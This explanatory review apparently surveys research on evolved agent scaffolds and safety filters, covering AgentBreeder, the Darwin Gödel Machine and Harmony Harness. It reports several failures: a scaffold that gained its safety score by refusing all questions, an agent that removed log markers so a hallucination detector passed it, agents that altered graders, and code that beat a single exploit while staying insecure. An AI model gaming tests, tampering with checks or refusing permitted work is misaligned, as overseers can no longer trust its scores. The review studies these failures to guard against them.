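The safest of the seven starting designs scored 40.8 ± 5.6 on safety. The three reported designs averaged 73.2, and this 79.4% relative increase is the paper's headline result. Most of the gain came from the DROP and MMLU runs. On GPQA, the reported design gained only 8.4 percentage points, and the confidence intervals overlap.

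AgentBreeder states in its summary that capability stayed the same or improved, which is true for MMLU and GPQA but not for DROP, where the reported design scored 16 points below the best starting design. The search in the DROP run also found a design with a capability of 79.0 and a safety score of 46.4, so the reported design gave up reading comprehension for most of its extra safety.

The experiments were small, with one run of about 200 designs per benchmark and only one benchmark that measured safety. Rosser and Foerster call the set-up a proof of concept. The safety score also seems to vary more than its confidence intervals suggest. None of the seven starting designs scored above 40.8 in the defensive runs, but one of them scored 55.6 ± 4.6 in a later comparison. A ten-point difference between two designs is therefore weak evidence that one is safer.

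### Refusing as a way to score well

The safest design from the GPQA run scored 95.2% on safety but 49.6% on helpfulness, a relative drop of 43% from the most helpful starting design. Rosser and Foerster explain that scaffolds tend to solve the safety test trivially, for example by replying "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" to any question outside their domain. Such a scaffold can still answer exam questions, so its capability score doesn't reveal these refusals. The safest design did about as well on GPQA as the starting designs.

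This is reward hacking through the choice of test questions, not through false acceptances. Every prompt in the safety test was harmful, so refusing was always the right answer, and even a perfect judge would have given full marks to a scaffold that refused everything. If the test had included 100 harmless requests alongside the 100 harmful ones and given points for answering them, that scaffold would have scored 50%.

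The exploit therefore supports only part of the argument about safety filters. It shows that a search will exploit a gap between a safety score and what the designers wanted, even when nobody designs it to. But the search produced a safe, unhelpful design, not a dangerous one that the judge had passed as safe. A filter that behaved like this design would make many false rejections.

One of the program's instructions to Claude may also have helped the search find the refusing design. Each time Claude rewrote a parent, the program gave it one instruction at random from a list of 25, seven of them about safety. One of the seven was to add a fail-safe that returns a default output if it detects harmful patterns. If each instruction was equally likely, Claude received this one about five times per run. A fail-safe that triggers too easily would behave just like the refusing design, though the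 paper does not trace the design to this instruction.

TruthfulQA exposed the problem because it rewards answers and the search had never selected designs by their scores on it. But a low helpfulness score doesn't prove that a design exploited the safety test. The most capable GPQA design scored 57.6% on helpfulness and only 52.0% on safety, so something other than constant refusal may have lowered its helpfulness score, such as overspecialisation in multiple-choice science questions.

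Rosser and Foerster had planned to report the design with the highest sum of capability and safety in each run, but they left out designs that they judged, on closer examination, to have exploited the safety score. If they had reported the refusing design for GPQA, the average safety gain would have been 117% instead of 79.4%. Even if the sum had included helpfulness, the refusing design would still have won on the test scores, by 176.0 to 172.8. A minimum helpfulness score would have excluded it, but someone would have had to choose the minimum.

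### When only capability counted

Rosser and Foerster also ran the search without the safety score and safety instructions. They kept the clusters and the request for new designs, so these runs test whether novelty pressure makes agents less safe when nothing selects for safety. They describe the effect on safety as insignificant. For each benchmark, the table compares the best evolved design with the best starting design.

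| Benchmark | Safety of starting design | Safety of evolved design |
|---|---|---|
| DROP | 31.2 ± 4.2 | 39.4 ± 4.4 |
| MMLU | 17.8 ± 3.4 | 58.0 ± 4.2 |
| GPQA | 55.6 ± 4.6 | 43.8 ± 4.4 |

The individual scores moved more than "insignificant" suggests, since the MMLU design gained 40 points and the GPQA design lost 12. But they moved in both directions, and the average rose from 34.9 to 47.1. Three designs from Hu and colleagues' earlier search, which also didn't select for safety, scored between 57.0 and 76.4 on the same test. By contrast, selecting for safety had a clear effect in the defensive runs. When Rosser and Foerster rewarded unsafe answers instead, the search produced designs somewhat less safe than the starting ones.

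This is evidence against the simple version of the worry, that a search for new and capable agents drifts towards unsafe ones by itself. The worked example assumed that unsafe candidates become five times as common among unfamiliar designs, and these runs show no such trend. The runs had no filter, so they cannot show whether a filter's errors would accumulate. With one run per benchmark and a noisy score, they could also have missed a modest decline in safety.

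Other kinds of self-improvement do make agents less safe. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, let agents store notes from harmless tasks and consult them later. Unsafe behaviour increased in all seven models on all three safety benchmarks. On a test of web-browsing agents, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. Padding the prompt to the same length with extra instructions had little effect, so the increase came from the content of the notes.

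The notes described how to complete tasks but not when to stop. Adding notes about refusals limited the damage, but the agents then refused more harmless tasks. These agents had no archive of competing designs and no novelty pressure, so the result suggests reusing successful behaviour can be enough to erode safety.

### How much a scaffold changes measured safety

In the defensive runs, scaffolds around the same small model had safety scores from 18.0% to 95.2%. In 2026 studies of newer models, the effect of ordinary scaffolds on safety ranged from large to almost none.

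*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared six models with and without three common scaffolds, using more than 60,000 scored answers about bias, truthfulness, flattery and refusals. A scaffold in which a second agent criticises the first agent's answer lowered the pooled safety score by only 0.8 percentage points. A scaffold that splits a question among several workers lowered it by 7.3 points, partly because the workers no longer saw the multiple-choice options. The effects varied widely between models. On the flattery questions, the splitting scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

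The critic scaffold also shows a less obvious form of excessive caution. Its critic looked mainly for unsafe, biased or incorrect answers, much like the ethical oversight agent proposed in AgentBreeder's safety instructions. Accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on bias questions where the passage contained the answer, but rose from 96.8% to 98.6% on those where the passage lacked the answer and the right response was to say so. The rate of refusing harmless requests barely changed, from 30.9% to 32.0%, so a check that counted only refusals would have missed most of the loss in performance.

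Counting refusals can also go wrong. Gringras classified them with a language model and found that a simple keyword search would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. Searching for "I'm sorry" to catch AgentBreeder's refusing designs might mislead a builder in the same way.

Scaffolds can have much larger effects on how models respond to harmful requests. Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, sent 50 harmful chemistry requests to models with and without five scaffolds built for scientific work. Without a scaffold, GPT-5.2 complied with 2% of the requests. With three of the scaffolds it complied with 20% to 72%, while the other two made little or no difference. With the newer GPT-6-Luna, no scaffold increased compliance with direct requests, but all five made the model more vulnerable to an attack that adapts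 to its answers.

People had built these scaffolds to be useful, and nobody had selected them for being unsafe. A search that rewards only usefulness could presumably find similar designs, even though AgentBreeder's three capability-only runs did not. AgentBreeder's scaffolds may also have looked less risky with GPT-4o mini than they would with a stronger model. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, found that the choice of scaffold affects safety more in stronger models.

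### Later searches with a fixed safety score

More recent methods try to rule out refusal as a shortcut to safety. *SHE* (Qu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) evolves the safety rules, memory and tool permissions around an agent while keeping the evaluation fixed. A check before testing rejects any edit that removes abilities unnecessarily or only appears to improve safety. The evolved version reduced the attack success rate from 8.6% to 5.5% and raised a measure of useful work from 33.5% to 47.6%.

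In the same comparison, another evolved defence cut successful attacks from 34.6% to 19.6%, but useful work also fell, from 38.7% to 25.4%. The two methods differ in many ways, so we can't tell from the comparison how much the checking step contributed. *SafeEvolve* (2026) uses a simpler safeguard that rejects any candidate that does worse than before on either safety or harmless tasks. *Harmony Harness* (2026) has both safety and usefulness as objectives, as AgentBreeder does, but it measures the security of code.

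In *MOAE*, Jiang, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested whether gains on a fixed safety score hold under a different evaluator. For each travel-planning request, their method tries the agent's original instructions and six rewrites, and scores each version on the task, on how well the agent used its tools, and on a risk scale from 0 to 1 that measures how far untrusted text influenced the agent. It keeps the Pareto front during the search and chooses one version at the end.

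Picking the safest version often made the agent worse at its job. With the Gemma model, average risk fell from 0.304 to 0.063, but the task score also fell, from 0.748 to 0.650. Excluding any version that did worse than the original on either measure reduced risk only to 0.208 but raised the task score to 0.844. This rule would exclude a version that became safe by refusing to plan trips.

Jiang and colleagues then rescored the results with an evaluator that the search had not used. The two evaluators ranked the candidates similarly, with a correlation of 0.91, and the chosen versions still had lower risk and higher task scores than the originals. The researchers warn that a search can still exploit blind spots in its evaluator. This search had few chances to do so because it produced only six rewrites per request. Each AgentBreeder run produces about 200 designs, and an open-ended loop has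 no limit.

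## The Darwin Gödel Machine and its hallucination detector

AgentBreeder's refusing design exploited the choice of test questions without changing the test itself. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, where coding agents rewrite their own code, one agent earned a perfect score by removing the evidence its test relied on. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports this from a side experiment on *tool-use hallucination*, which is when an agent writes out the results of a tool it never ran.

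### How the agents rewrite themselves

The name comes from the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impractical, so Zhang and colleagues rely on coding tests instead. The search starts from one simple agent, a language model with a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. The model never changes, so any improvement has to come from the scaffold, the code around the model.

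1. The program picks a parent from the archive.
2. A second language model reads the parent's log from a failed task and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes that change to a copy of its own code.
4. The program tests the new agent on ten coding tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. The new agent enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

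The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to the weight

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

where α is the share of tasks the agent solved and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent that solves half its tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5. One that solves a fifth has a weight of only 0.047. But after ten working children the stronger agent's weight drops to 0.045, and the weaker one becomes slightly more likely to be the next parent.

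Zhang and colleagues call the second factor a novelty bonus. It favours agents that the search has rarely used, but it doesn't measure how much an agent differs from the others, so the novelty pressure is weaker than in novelty search or MAP-Elites.

Over 80 iterations, the Darwin Gödel Machine's best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software issues, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists a successor, built on a different model, that reached 78.3% on a 60-task subset of SWE-bench.

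The table compares the full system with three reduced versions, using a subset of Polyglot on which the first agent scored 14.0%.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent writes every modification | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always modifies the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

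Without an archive, the agents barely improved, because a bad modification damages every agent that comes after it. In the full system, two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents.

### A detector for faked tool calls

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model inside the SWE-bench agents, sometimes faked tool calls when its input grew very long. In one example, it wrote a log showing six passing tests, although none had run. Sakana AI, one of the organisations behind the system, explains in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the fake log becomes part of the model's input, so the agent later proceeds as if its code had passed.

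Zhang and colleagues ran the search again for 150 iterations, this time to reduce these hallucinations. The agent's code added markers to its log whenever it called a tool, and a separate function checked the model's ordinary text for those markers. If they appeared there, the model had imitated a tool call without making one.

Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks. On each task, it could earn up to one point for a log without hallucinations. If the log was clean, it could earn a second point if every call to the model had used tools. The final score was the average across the three tasks, so the maximum was 2. The researchers hid the checking functions from the agents and told them not to change the markers.

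The agent labeled node 96 scored 1.67, the score that two perfect tasks and one half-solved task would give. Its ancestors had first improved the logging of tool calls to make hallucinations easier to detect. They then tried several fixes, such as deleting a supposed tool result from the model's text if the tool had not run. Zhang and colleagues count this as a partial solution without hacking. Deleting the false result also removes text that the detector would have flagged, but the agent first checks whether the tool ran, and the deletion keeps the false result from misleading the model later.

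Node 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications to the original agent. The second replaced the marked log entries with a new record format that had no markers. The detector found no markers, so the agent passed even though the hallucinations remained. Anyone who chose an agent from this run by score alone would have picked node 114 over node 96.

The evidence for node 96 is also limited. The paper reports no retest on other tasks, and with only three tasks, luck can affect which of many agents the search picks as best.

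It is hard to say whether the model meant to defeat the detector. The comment in the changed code reads "Use structured format instead of text markers", which could describe routine tidying. The agent could not see the checking functions, but it was told to leave the markers alone, which revealed that they mattered. The search would have rewarded the edit in either case, because breaking the logging produces a perfect score.

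### Hidden and visible checks

Zhang and colleagues found that this kind of hacking happened more often when the agents could see the checking functions. They don't report rates or the number of runs they compared, so the size of the effect is unknown. Node 114 shows that hiding the functions did not always prevent the hacking. Sakana AI writes that agents removed the markers "in some cases", which suggests that node 114 was not the only one, but the company doesn't give a count.

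However, a visible test doesn't always lead to hacking. In the main coding experiment, the model that proposed improvements received the private tests for the failed task and an instruction to suggest only general changes. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and code changes and found no sign of agents memorising the answers.

Tests on other tasks support these results. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the original agent, and hard-coded SWE-bench answers would not have helped it there. The gain was smaller when the best agent from the Polyglot run was tested on SWE-bench, where it scored 24.5%, compared with 20.0% for the original agent.

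### Tampering and misclassification

In a misclassification, the filter has accurate information about the candidate but labels it wrongly. This happened with the fooling images, where the classifier received every pixel and still labelled static as a lion. Node 114 instead changed the information the filter received. The checking function worked as written, but it read a log that the candidate's own code had produced.

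One way to distinguish a classifier's blind spot from altered logging is to rerun the candidate with the original logging restored. A classifier with a blind spot would make the same error again, whereas node 114's faked calls would presumably show up again.

The first two premises of the argument about safety filters don't have to hold for tampering to work. The hallucinations were the kind the detector was built to catch, so node 114 didn't have to reach behaviour that was new to the detector. A log without markers was in a sense unfamiliar to the detector, but the search produced it by switching off a signal, and more examples of hallucination would not have prepared the detector for that.

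The usual repairs therefore help much less. Suppose a detector misses 5 out of 100 hallucinating agents while the markers are in place. Better training might reduce this to 1, but an agent that has removed the markers passes every time. Repeated testing, which exposes lucky elites, would give node 114 the same perfect score. The edit is also part of the agent's code, so its offspring would inherit it unless a later change restored the markers.

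In terms of the four filter positions, the detector was part of the score, but candidates could edit the code that supplied its evidence. Hiding the checking functions did not protect that code. The detector would have been much harder to disable in this way if its record of tool calls had come from outside the agent.

### What the archive contributed

Zhang and colleagues don't report running the hallucination experiment without an archive. Their comparisons cover only the coding benchmarks, so the results don't show whether the archive made tampering more likely.

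The archive was probably not necessary for an agent to remove the markers. Node 114 was two edits away from the original agent, so reaching it did not take a long series of intermediate agents, and a loop without an archive would also have had 150 chances to remove them. The archive may have limited the damage. In the version without one, each working agent replaces the last regardless of its score, so an edit that removed the markers would have carried over to the next agent. The archive kept node 96 and its ancestors on a separate branch.

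The parent-selection rule may also have kept the edit from spreading, because it excludes agents with perfect scores. If the rule applied unchanged in this experiment, node 114 could not become a parent, and its false success could not accumulate as premise 3 describes. This protection would be accidental, and the rule would not exclude an agent that cheated but scored slightly lower.

*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about archives. The researchers combined the Darwin Gödel Machine's code for choosing parents and updating the archive with another evolutionary framework, and had language models speed up programs that check permissions. One such program saves the result of a permission check and repeats the check only when the user's access token changes. This is safe until the service lets permissions depend on someone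 else's grant, which can be withdrawn without changing the token. If the grant is withdrawn, the program keeps relying on the saved result and acts without permission.

The researchers introduced a change of this kind partway through 48 runs. In 22 of them, the loop kept selecting an unsafe program because of its high score on the old tests, even though each run's archive also held a correct program. When the researchers updated the stored scores and continued the search, all 48 runs selected programs that were correct on the main tests. On separately written tests, 3 of the 48 were still unsafe, compared with 25 when the scores were not updated.

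These programs did not tamper with anything, and novelty pressure did not cause the failures. The results do support part of premise 3, since an archive can preserve a mistaken approval long after better evidence is available. But the archive also contained a safe program to go back to. In 14 cases from a related test, the current program and both proposed replacements failed the checks. Keeping the current program left all 14 cases unsafe, while going back to the original program made all 14 safe.

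### Safeguards and successors

Zhang and colleagues ran all agents in isolated environments with time limits and restricted network access. They monitored the changes, confined the search to the agents' own Python code, and did not use the resulting agents in real software development. These measures limit the harm a bad agent can do, but they don't make its score more accurate.

Sakana AI says that the traceable record of code changes made node 114's tampering easy to catch, but that preventing such attempts will take more work. Reading two short edits is quick, but checking every branch of a large archive would take much longer, and a less suspicious score might not prompt anyone to look. The paper also suggests building a component that agents cannot modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest of the system.

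*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) takes up part of this idea. Its agents can also rewrite the procedure that proposes improvements, but they cannot edit the evaluator or task data, partly to prevent evaluation gaming. The paper's safety discussion acknowledges that agents could still game the training score, but gives no rate for such gaming. Agents never see the final test tasks, and their gains in judging research papers and designing robot rewards carried over to those tasks, which is some evidence that they had not merely gamed their training scores.

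*Hyperagents* changes how parents are selected in a way that could make a false score more influential. Agents with perfect scores can now become parents, and the average of the three best scores replaces the fixed midpoint of 0.5 in the weight formula. Suppose the three best agents all score 0.4, and one of them then gets 1.0 by cheating. The midpoint rises from 0.4 to 0.6, and the cheating agent becomes about eight times as likely to be a parent as an honest agent with a score of 0.4 and the same number of children.

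*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) criticises both systems for keeping their evaluation criteria fixed, which it says exposes them to reward hacking and their judges' biases. Its method evolves the evaluators along with the agents, and promotes a new evaluator only after a check against ground truth that doesn't depend on any evaluator.

This seems to contradict the reasoning in *Hyperagents*, but the two papers mostly address different failures. Keeping the evaluator out of reach prevents tampering, but a long search can still find its blind spots. Changing the evaluator can remove blind spots, but it also gives the search a new way to influence its own test, which is why the separate check matters.

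*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* describes another successor, AIDE², which keeps a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation. The checking functions that node 114 defeated were also hidden, so hiding the evaluation would not be enough if the agent's own code still supplied the evidence being checked.

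## Harmony Harness: a perfect security score on insecure code

The hallucination detector in the Darwin Gödel Machine failed because it relied on evidence produced by the agent's own code. In *Harmony Harness* (October 2026), Yu, Miculicich and colleagues kept the test out of the agents' reach and measured security by attacking the code the agents wrote. One version of their search still got a perfect security score with insecure code.

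The candidates are scaffolds for writing software. Each is a complete Python package, and the search can change any part of it. The search starts from a simple agent that can read files, write files and run commands. The same language model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, runs inside every scaffold and also proposes the changes.

### Exploits as the security test

Most of the experiments use the *SecRepoBench* benchmark (Shen, Dilgren et al., 2025). Each task removes a security-sensitive piece of code from a real C or C++ project, and the agent has to write a replacement. The project's own unit tests check whether the new code works. To check security, the benchmark runs the program on one input that crashed the original vulnerable version. If the program doesn't crash, the code counts as secure.

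A second benchmark, from Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025), in *BaxBench*, asks for complete web back ends and attacks them with working exploits.

Yu and colleagues took three sets of 30 tasks from SecRepoBench. The search gets feedback only from the first set, and the other two are held out. The second set involves the same crash families as the first, while the third involves different ones. The main measure, the combined score, is the share of tasks on which the code both works and resists the exploit. Each task is worth 3.3 percentage points.

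### Keeping several trade-offs alive

A search with two goals can drift towards whichever is easier to improve. To prevent this, Yu and colleagues divide the search into subproblems that weight functionality and security differently. Each subproblem stores its own scaffold and replaces it when a child has a lower value of

g(H) = max[λ₁(z₁ − f₁(H)), λ₂(z₂ − f₂(H))].

Here f₁ and f₂ are the functionality and security scores of scaffold H, z₁ and z₂ are the best scores any scaffold has reached so far on each, and λ₁ and λ₂ are the subproblem's weights. This weighted Tchebycheff formula scores a scaffold by its larger weighted shortfall from those best scores, so a child cannot make up for poor security with slightly better functionality.

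In one run, candidate A scored 70.0 on functionality and 70.0 on security, while candidate B scored 56.7 and 76.7. The best scores so far were therefore 70.0 on functionality and 76.7 on security. A was 6.7 points below the best security score, and B was 13.3 points below the best functionality score.

| Weights (functionality, security) | g for A | g for B | Scaffold kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 3.35 | 6.65 | A |
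| 0.25, 0.75 | 5.03 | 3.33 | B |

Both scaffolds survive and can have children. A weighted sum would also have kept both here, but it can miss balanced candidates. Suppose three scaffolds score 90 and 50, 50 and 90, and 68 and 68. Whatever the weights, one of the first two has a weighted sum of at least 70, so the third never wins. With equal weights, the Tchebycheff formula gives 20, 20 and 11, and the balanced scaffold wins because it has the lowest value.

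The real trade-off was small. Two generations later, a child scored 70.0 and 76.7, matching the better of A and B on each measure. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their method should help most where functionality and security conflict more than they did here.

Harmony Harness also tests other acceptance rules with the rest of the method unchanged. From a starting scaffold that scored 56.7% on security, the Tchebycheff rule reached 93.3%, compared with 73.3% for a weighted sum and 60.0% for a hard constraint. The hard constraint barely improved on the starting scaffold because it treats all scaffolds above its threshold as equally good, as a safety gate does. These scores come from the 30 tasks the search optimised, so they may overstate how secure the code would be on other tasks.

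### The variant that scored 100%

In another variant, Yu and colleagues let the model that proposes changes read the grader's raw error output, and the search accepted any child whose functionality score did not fall. The starting scaffold had a combined score of 46.7% on the 30 search tasks, and this variant reached 100% on functionality, security and the combined score. The researchers inspected the winning scaffold's logs and found that the code it wrote was not secure.

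The benchmark ran a real exploit against each program, and every exploit failed, so the perfect score did not come from a learned classifier misjudging the code. Yu and colleagues blame the acceptance rule, because it relied on scores from the same tasks the search was using to improve its scaffolds.

Code can block one exploit and still be insecure. Suppose a program copies its input into a 1,000-byte buffer, and the exploit sends 5,000 bytes. Rejecting inputs over 4,000 bytes blocks the exploit, but a 2,000-byte input still overflows the buffer. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) makes the same point about software patches, which can pass every replayed check even when the defect can still be reached by another path.

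*P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in the Java library plexus-utils that let a malicious archive place files outside the intended folder when it was unpacked. A 2016 fix stopped the reported attack by rejecting any file whose full path did not begin with the folder's path. But if the folder was called "target", a file in a neighbouring folder called "target_EVIL" still passed, because its path began with the same characters. The project closed this gap more than nine years later.

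Iranmanesh and colleagues then had one AI agent patch 101 known vulnerabilities while another attacked the patches. In 41% of runs, the attacker found a different working exploit for the same weakness after the patch blocked the first one.

Yu and colleagues don't describe what was wrong with the insecure code that got the perfect score, and they give no held-out score for this variant. They also changed the feedback and the acceptance rule together, so we can't tell which mattered more. The rule tested only functionality, so it did not select for security. The raw error output may have helped the model tailor its changes to particular exploits. If so, this is a case of learning from the filter's feedback as well as a bad acceptance rule.

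The variant had no rule that favoured unfamiliar scaffolds, so the failure did not require novelty pressure. The failure also differs from the tampering in the Darwin Gödel Machine, because Yu and colleagues had protected the scoring files. When they left those files writable in a separate test, scaffolds altered the grader.

### Which gains carried over to new tasks

The main version of Harmony Harness did well on tasks not used in the search. The table gives combined scores on SecRepoBench, averaged over three runs. The last column shows each method's security gain on the dissimilar tasks divided by its gain on the search tasks. Meta-Harness is an earlier method that rewrites the whole scaffold at once.

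| Scaffold | Search tasks | Similar held-out tasks | Dissimilar held-out tasks | Security gain retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting scaffold | 46.7% | 50.0% | 36.7% | n/a |
| Meta-Harness | 53.3% | 56.7% | 43.3% | 20% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 60.0% | 53.3% | 33.3% | 0% |
| Harmony Harness | 76.7% | 86.7% | 66.7% | 55% |

The Darwin Gödel Machine, run here with functionality and security merged into one reward, raised its security score on the search tasks from 56.7% to 76.7%. Its score stayed at 66.7% on the similar tasks and 46.7% on the dissimilar tasks.

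Yu and colleagues found the reason in the code of several Darwin Gödel Machine agents, which had the search tasks' bug types written into it. One agent assumed that every bug was an out-of-bounds read in code that decodes text, and another came with a series of fixes for out-of-bounds writes. These assumptions were right often enough on the search tasks for the agents to survive. On dissimilar tasks in BaxBench, the same method retained 34% of its security gain, but this amounted to only one task out of 28.

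Harmony Harness stores general code separately from code written for a particular benchmark. One of its operations looks for fixed assumptions in the general code and either removes them or moves them to the benchmark's folder. Yu and colleagues credit this operation with preventing the hard-coding they saw in the Darwin Gödel Machine. The direct evidence is limited, since they tested the operation on six tasks and it gained one task in each of two comparisons.

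The held-out scores are also imprecise. With 30 tasks, the margin of error is about 12 points around 86.7% and 17 points around 66.7%. The lead over the other methods is probably too large to be chance, but the 20-point drop from similar to dissimilar tasks may be partly due to which tasks fell in each set.

Some of the improvement may also come from doing more work per task. On BaxBench, the evolved scaffold used about 63,000 tokens (word fragments) per task, roughly twice as many as the starting one. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) compared a different scaffold-evolution method with making five attempts and letting the model choose the best. Without access to test results, the five attempts solved 72.3% of a set of command-line tasks on average. Scaffold evolution solved 67.4% with a comparable budget, and a single attempt with the original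 scaffold solved 68.2%. Yu and colleagues report no such comparison for Harmony Harness.

Held-out tasks can also share a weakness with the search tasks. *Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes shortcuts that work on particular tasks from those that work across a whole benchmark. Recognising one question and opening the right document won't help an agent on new questions, but learning where the benchmark usually puts its answers will.

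Zhu and colleagues look for shortcuts of the second kind by changing a benchmark's format but not its tasks. On 21 held-out programming tasks, HarnessEvolve's scaffold scored 8.57 percentage points higher than its starting point. After they reformatted the bug reports and reordered the fields in the tools' output, the gain was 3.81 points. The difference is one task, so this is weak evidence for a plausible effect.

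SecRepoBench's held-out tasks use the same kind of security test as its search tasks. The search could therefore produce a scaffold whose code stops quietly on strange input instead of crashing, and that code might pass on held-out tasks too, provided it still passed the unit tests. The inspection that exposed the perfect score might reveal this problem, but a higher held-out score would not.

Results on other benchmarks are more reassuring. A scaffold evolved only on BaxBench had a combined score of 70.0% on the SecRepoBench search tasks, compared with 46.7% for the starting scaffold. Evolving on SecRepoBench raised the combined score on BaxBench from 42.9% to 57.1%. BaxBench tests whole web applications, while SecRepoBench tests repairs to C code, so a trick specific to one benchmark's exploits would be unlikely to help on the other.

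### A model that reads every code change

Yu and colleagues also designed an *overfitting gate* to catch hard-coded shortcuts before the search tests them. A language model reads the changes from parent to child, along with the diagnosis that prompted them, and rates the risk from 0 to 1. The search rejects the child if the risk exceeds a threshold. The model does not see the logs of failed tasks because, according to the researchers, a model that has seen a real failure can justify any edit that addresses it and ends up accepting everything.

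To calibrate the gate, they planned to insert known flaws into five real scaffolds, one flaw at a time. The 11 kinds of flaw vary in how easy they are to spot:

- Some name a search task or a software project directly in the code.
- Others tune a setting, such as the number of retries, to suit the search tasks.
- The subtlest look like sensible general advice but are true only of the crash types in the search tasks.

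Four of the edits look suspicious but are harmless, to test for false alarms. One is a tool that is named after the benchmark but would work equally well on any project. Each version, including the unmodified scaffolds, gets three verdicts, for a total of 240.

The researchers might misjudge the subtlest flaws and the harmless edits, so they also plan to run the scaffolds. To test for overfitting, they subtract an edit's gain on held-out tasks from its gain on search tasks. If an edit adds 10 points on the search tasks and loses 2 on the held-out ones, the gap is 12, which marks it as overfitting. If it adds 10 points on both, the gap is zero.

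The paper reports no detection rates, false-alarm rates or chosen threshold, so the gate's accuracy is unknown. A similar experiment suggests that accuracy could depend heavily on the model. Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, planted pairs of edits in recorded scaffold changes. Each pair had one harmful edit and one harmless edit in the same place with the same apparent purpose. Eight language models had to find the harmful lines. The least sensitive model found 24.8% of them and wrongly flagged 0.2% of the harmless edits, while the most sensitive found 86.7% and wrongly flagged 9.3%.

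Wang, Zhang and Shao then ran a cheaper model on published records from real systems. It flagged at least one edit in 63.1% of the Darwin Gödel Machine's iterations, and the best final agents still contained an average of 3.5 flagged edits. This fits the worry that an archive preserves mistakes, but the rate is hard to interpret because the model had wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless planted edits. If that error rate applied to every harmless edit and the errors were independent, a change containing ten harmless edits would trigger a false alarm 48% of the time. Ordinary edits may be easier to clear than the planted ones, which were chosen to resemble tampering.

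Planted flaws also cover only the tricks the researchers thought of, and a long search may find others. If the gate and the proposer use the same model, they may miss the same problems, because the gate is likely to judge an edit general if the proposer did. Yu and colleagues planned to compare judges from the same and different model families, but give no results. They treat the gate as a first screen that takes little compute, not a replacement for held-out tasks.

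### Different code without different scores

Yu and colleagues separately measured how varied their scaffolds were. They pooled 137 variants from 34 runs on BaxBench and compared every pair with the formula

D = 0.4 × d_text + 0.3 × d_structure + 0.3 × d_lines.

Each d is one minus the share of features that two scaffolds have in common. If two scaffolds contain 100 distinct lines of code between them and share 80, d_lines is 0.2. The text measure uses short sequences of words and symbols, including those in prompts. The structure measure uses only the arrangement of the code, so renaming a variable or rewording a prompt doesn't change it.

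The average distance between two variants was 0.345, which suggests a varied population, but the average distance from a variant to its nearest neighbour was only 0.014. When the researchers joined variants within 0.05 of each other, the 137 variants formed 9 groups. A stricter limit of 0.001 gave 112, so the count depends on the limit. The pool also included intermediate versions that differed from the next by a single edit, which made it look more repetitive than the set of finished scaffolds.

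Code distance barely predicted differences in performance. Among the 31 variants with scores, the correlation between code distance and distance in functionality and security scores was 0.03. Some pairs with a code distance of zero were up to 0.9 apart in score, out of a possible 1.41.

One reason is that much of a scaffold's behaviour is decided only when it runs. One evolved scaffold planned seven different workflows over 28 tasks, but it counted as a single design under the code measure. Conversely, rewording a long prompt can produce a large code distance without changing what the agent does.

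This weakens the claim that pressure for diversity produces new behaviour, at least where a loop measures diversity by code, as RankEvolve and AgentBreeder do. If their measures work like this one, some of the designs they preserve as new will be old designs written in different code. The loops would then put less pressure on a safety filter than the argument's first premise assumes.

The result does not show that novelty pressure fails in general. Harmony Harness never rewarded differences in code, so its variants show what happens without that pressure. Scores are also a crude measure of behaviour, since two scaffolds can each solve half the tasks without solving any of the same ones. The 31 scored variants had survived long enough to be tested, and this selection may have hidden a relationship that exists among all 137.

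The weak correlation also means that a loop cannot safely skip the security test for a child just because its code is nearly identical to an approved parent's, since a small edit can change a scaffold's performance drastically. Yu and colleagues recommend comparing the workflows that scaffolds plan, the tools they call and the tasks they pass. A search that rewarded such differences would be more likely to find new behaviour, and so more cases that a filter had never encountered.

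## Stronger filters: retraining, ensembles and refusing unfamiliar candidates

When a search keeps reaching cases absent from the filter's training data, the builder can keep the filter in the search loop and try to improve it. The main options are to retrain it on the mistakes the search has exposed, combine it with other filters, or make it refuse any candidate too unlike its training data.

### Retraining on discovered failures

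Retraining is a cycle in which the builder runs the search against the current filter, finds out which accepted candidates are actually unsafe, adds them to the training data with the correct label, retrains the filter and repeats the search. Repeating the search matters because, after retraining, both the digit networks and the chatbot in Rainbow Teaming handled stored failures much better than failures found by a new search.

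Labelling is the hard part. The filter can't label its own false acceptances, because it has already classified them as safe, and training on those labels would reinforce the error. Checking accepted candidates at random is slow, because most of them are safe. A labeller with limited time should start with the unfamiliar ones, but even among those, only about one in 22 was unsafe in the earlier worked example.

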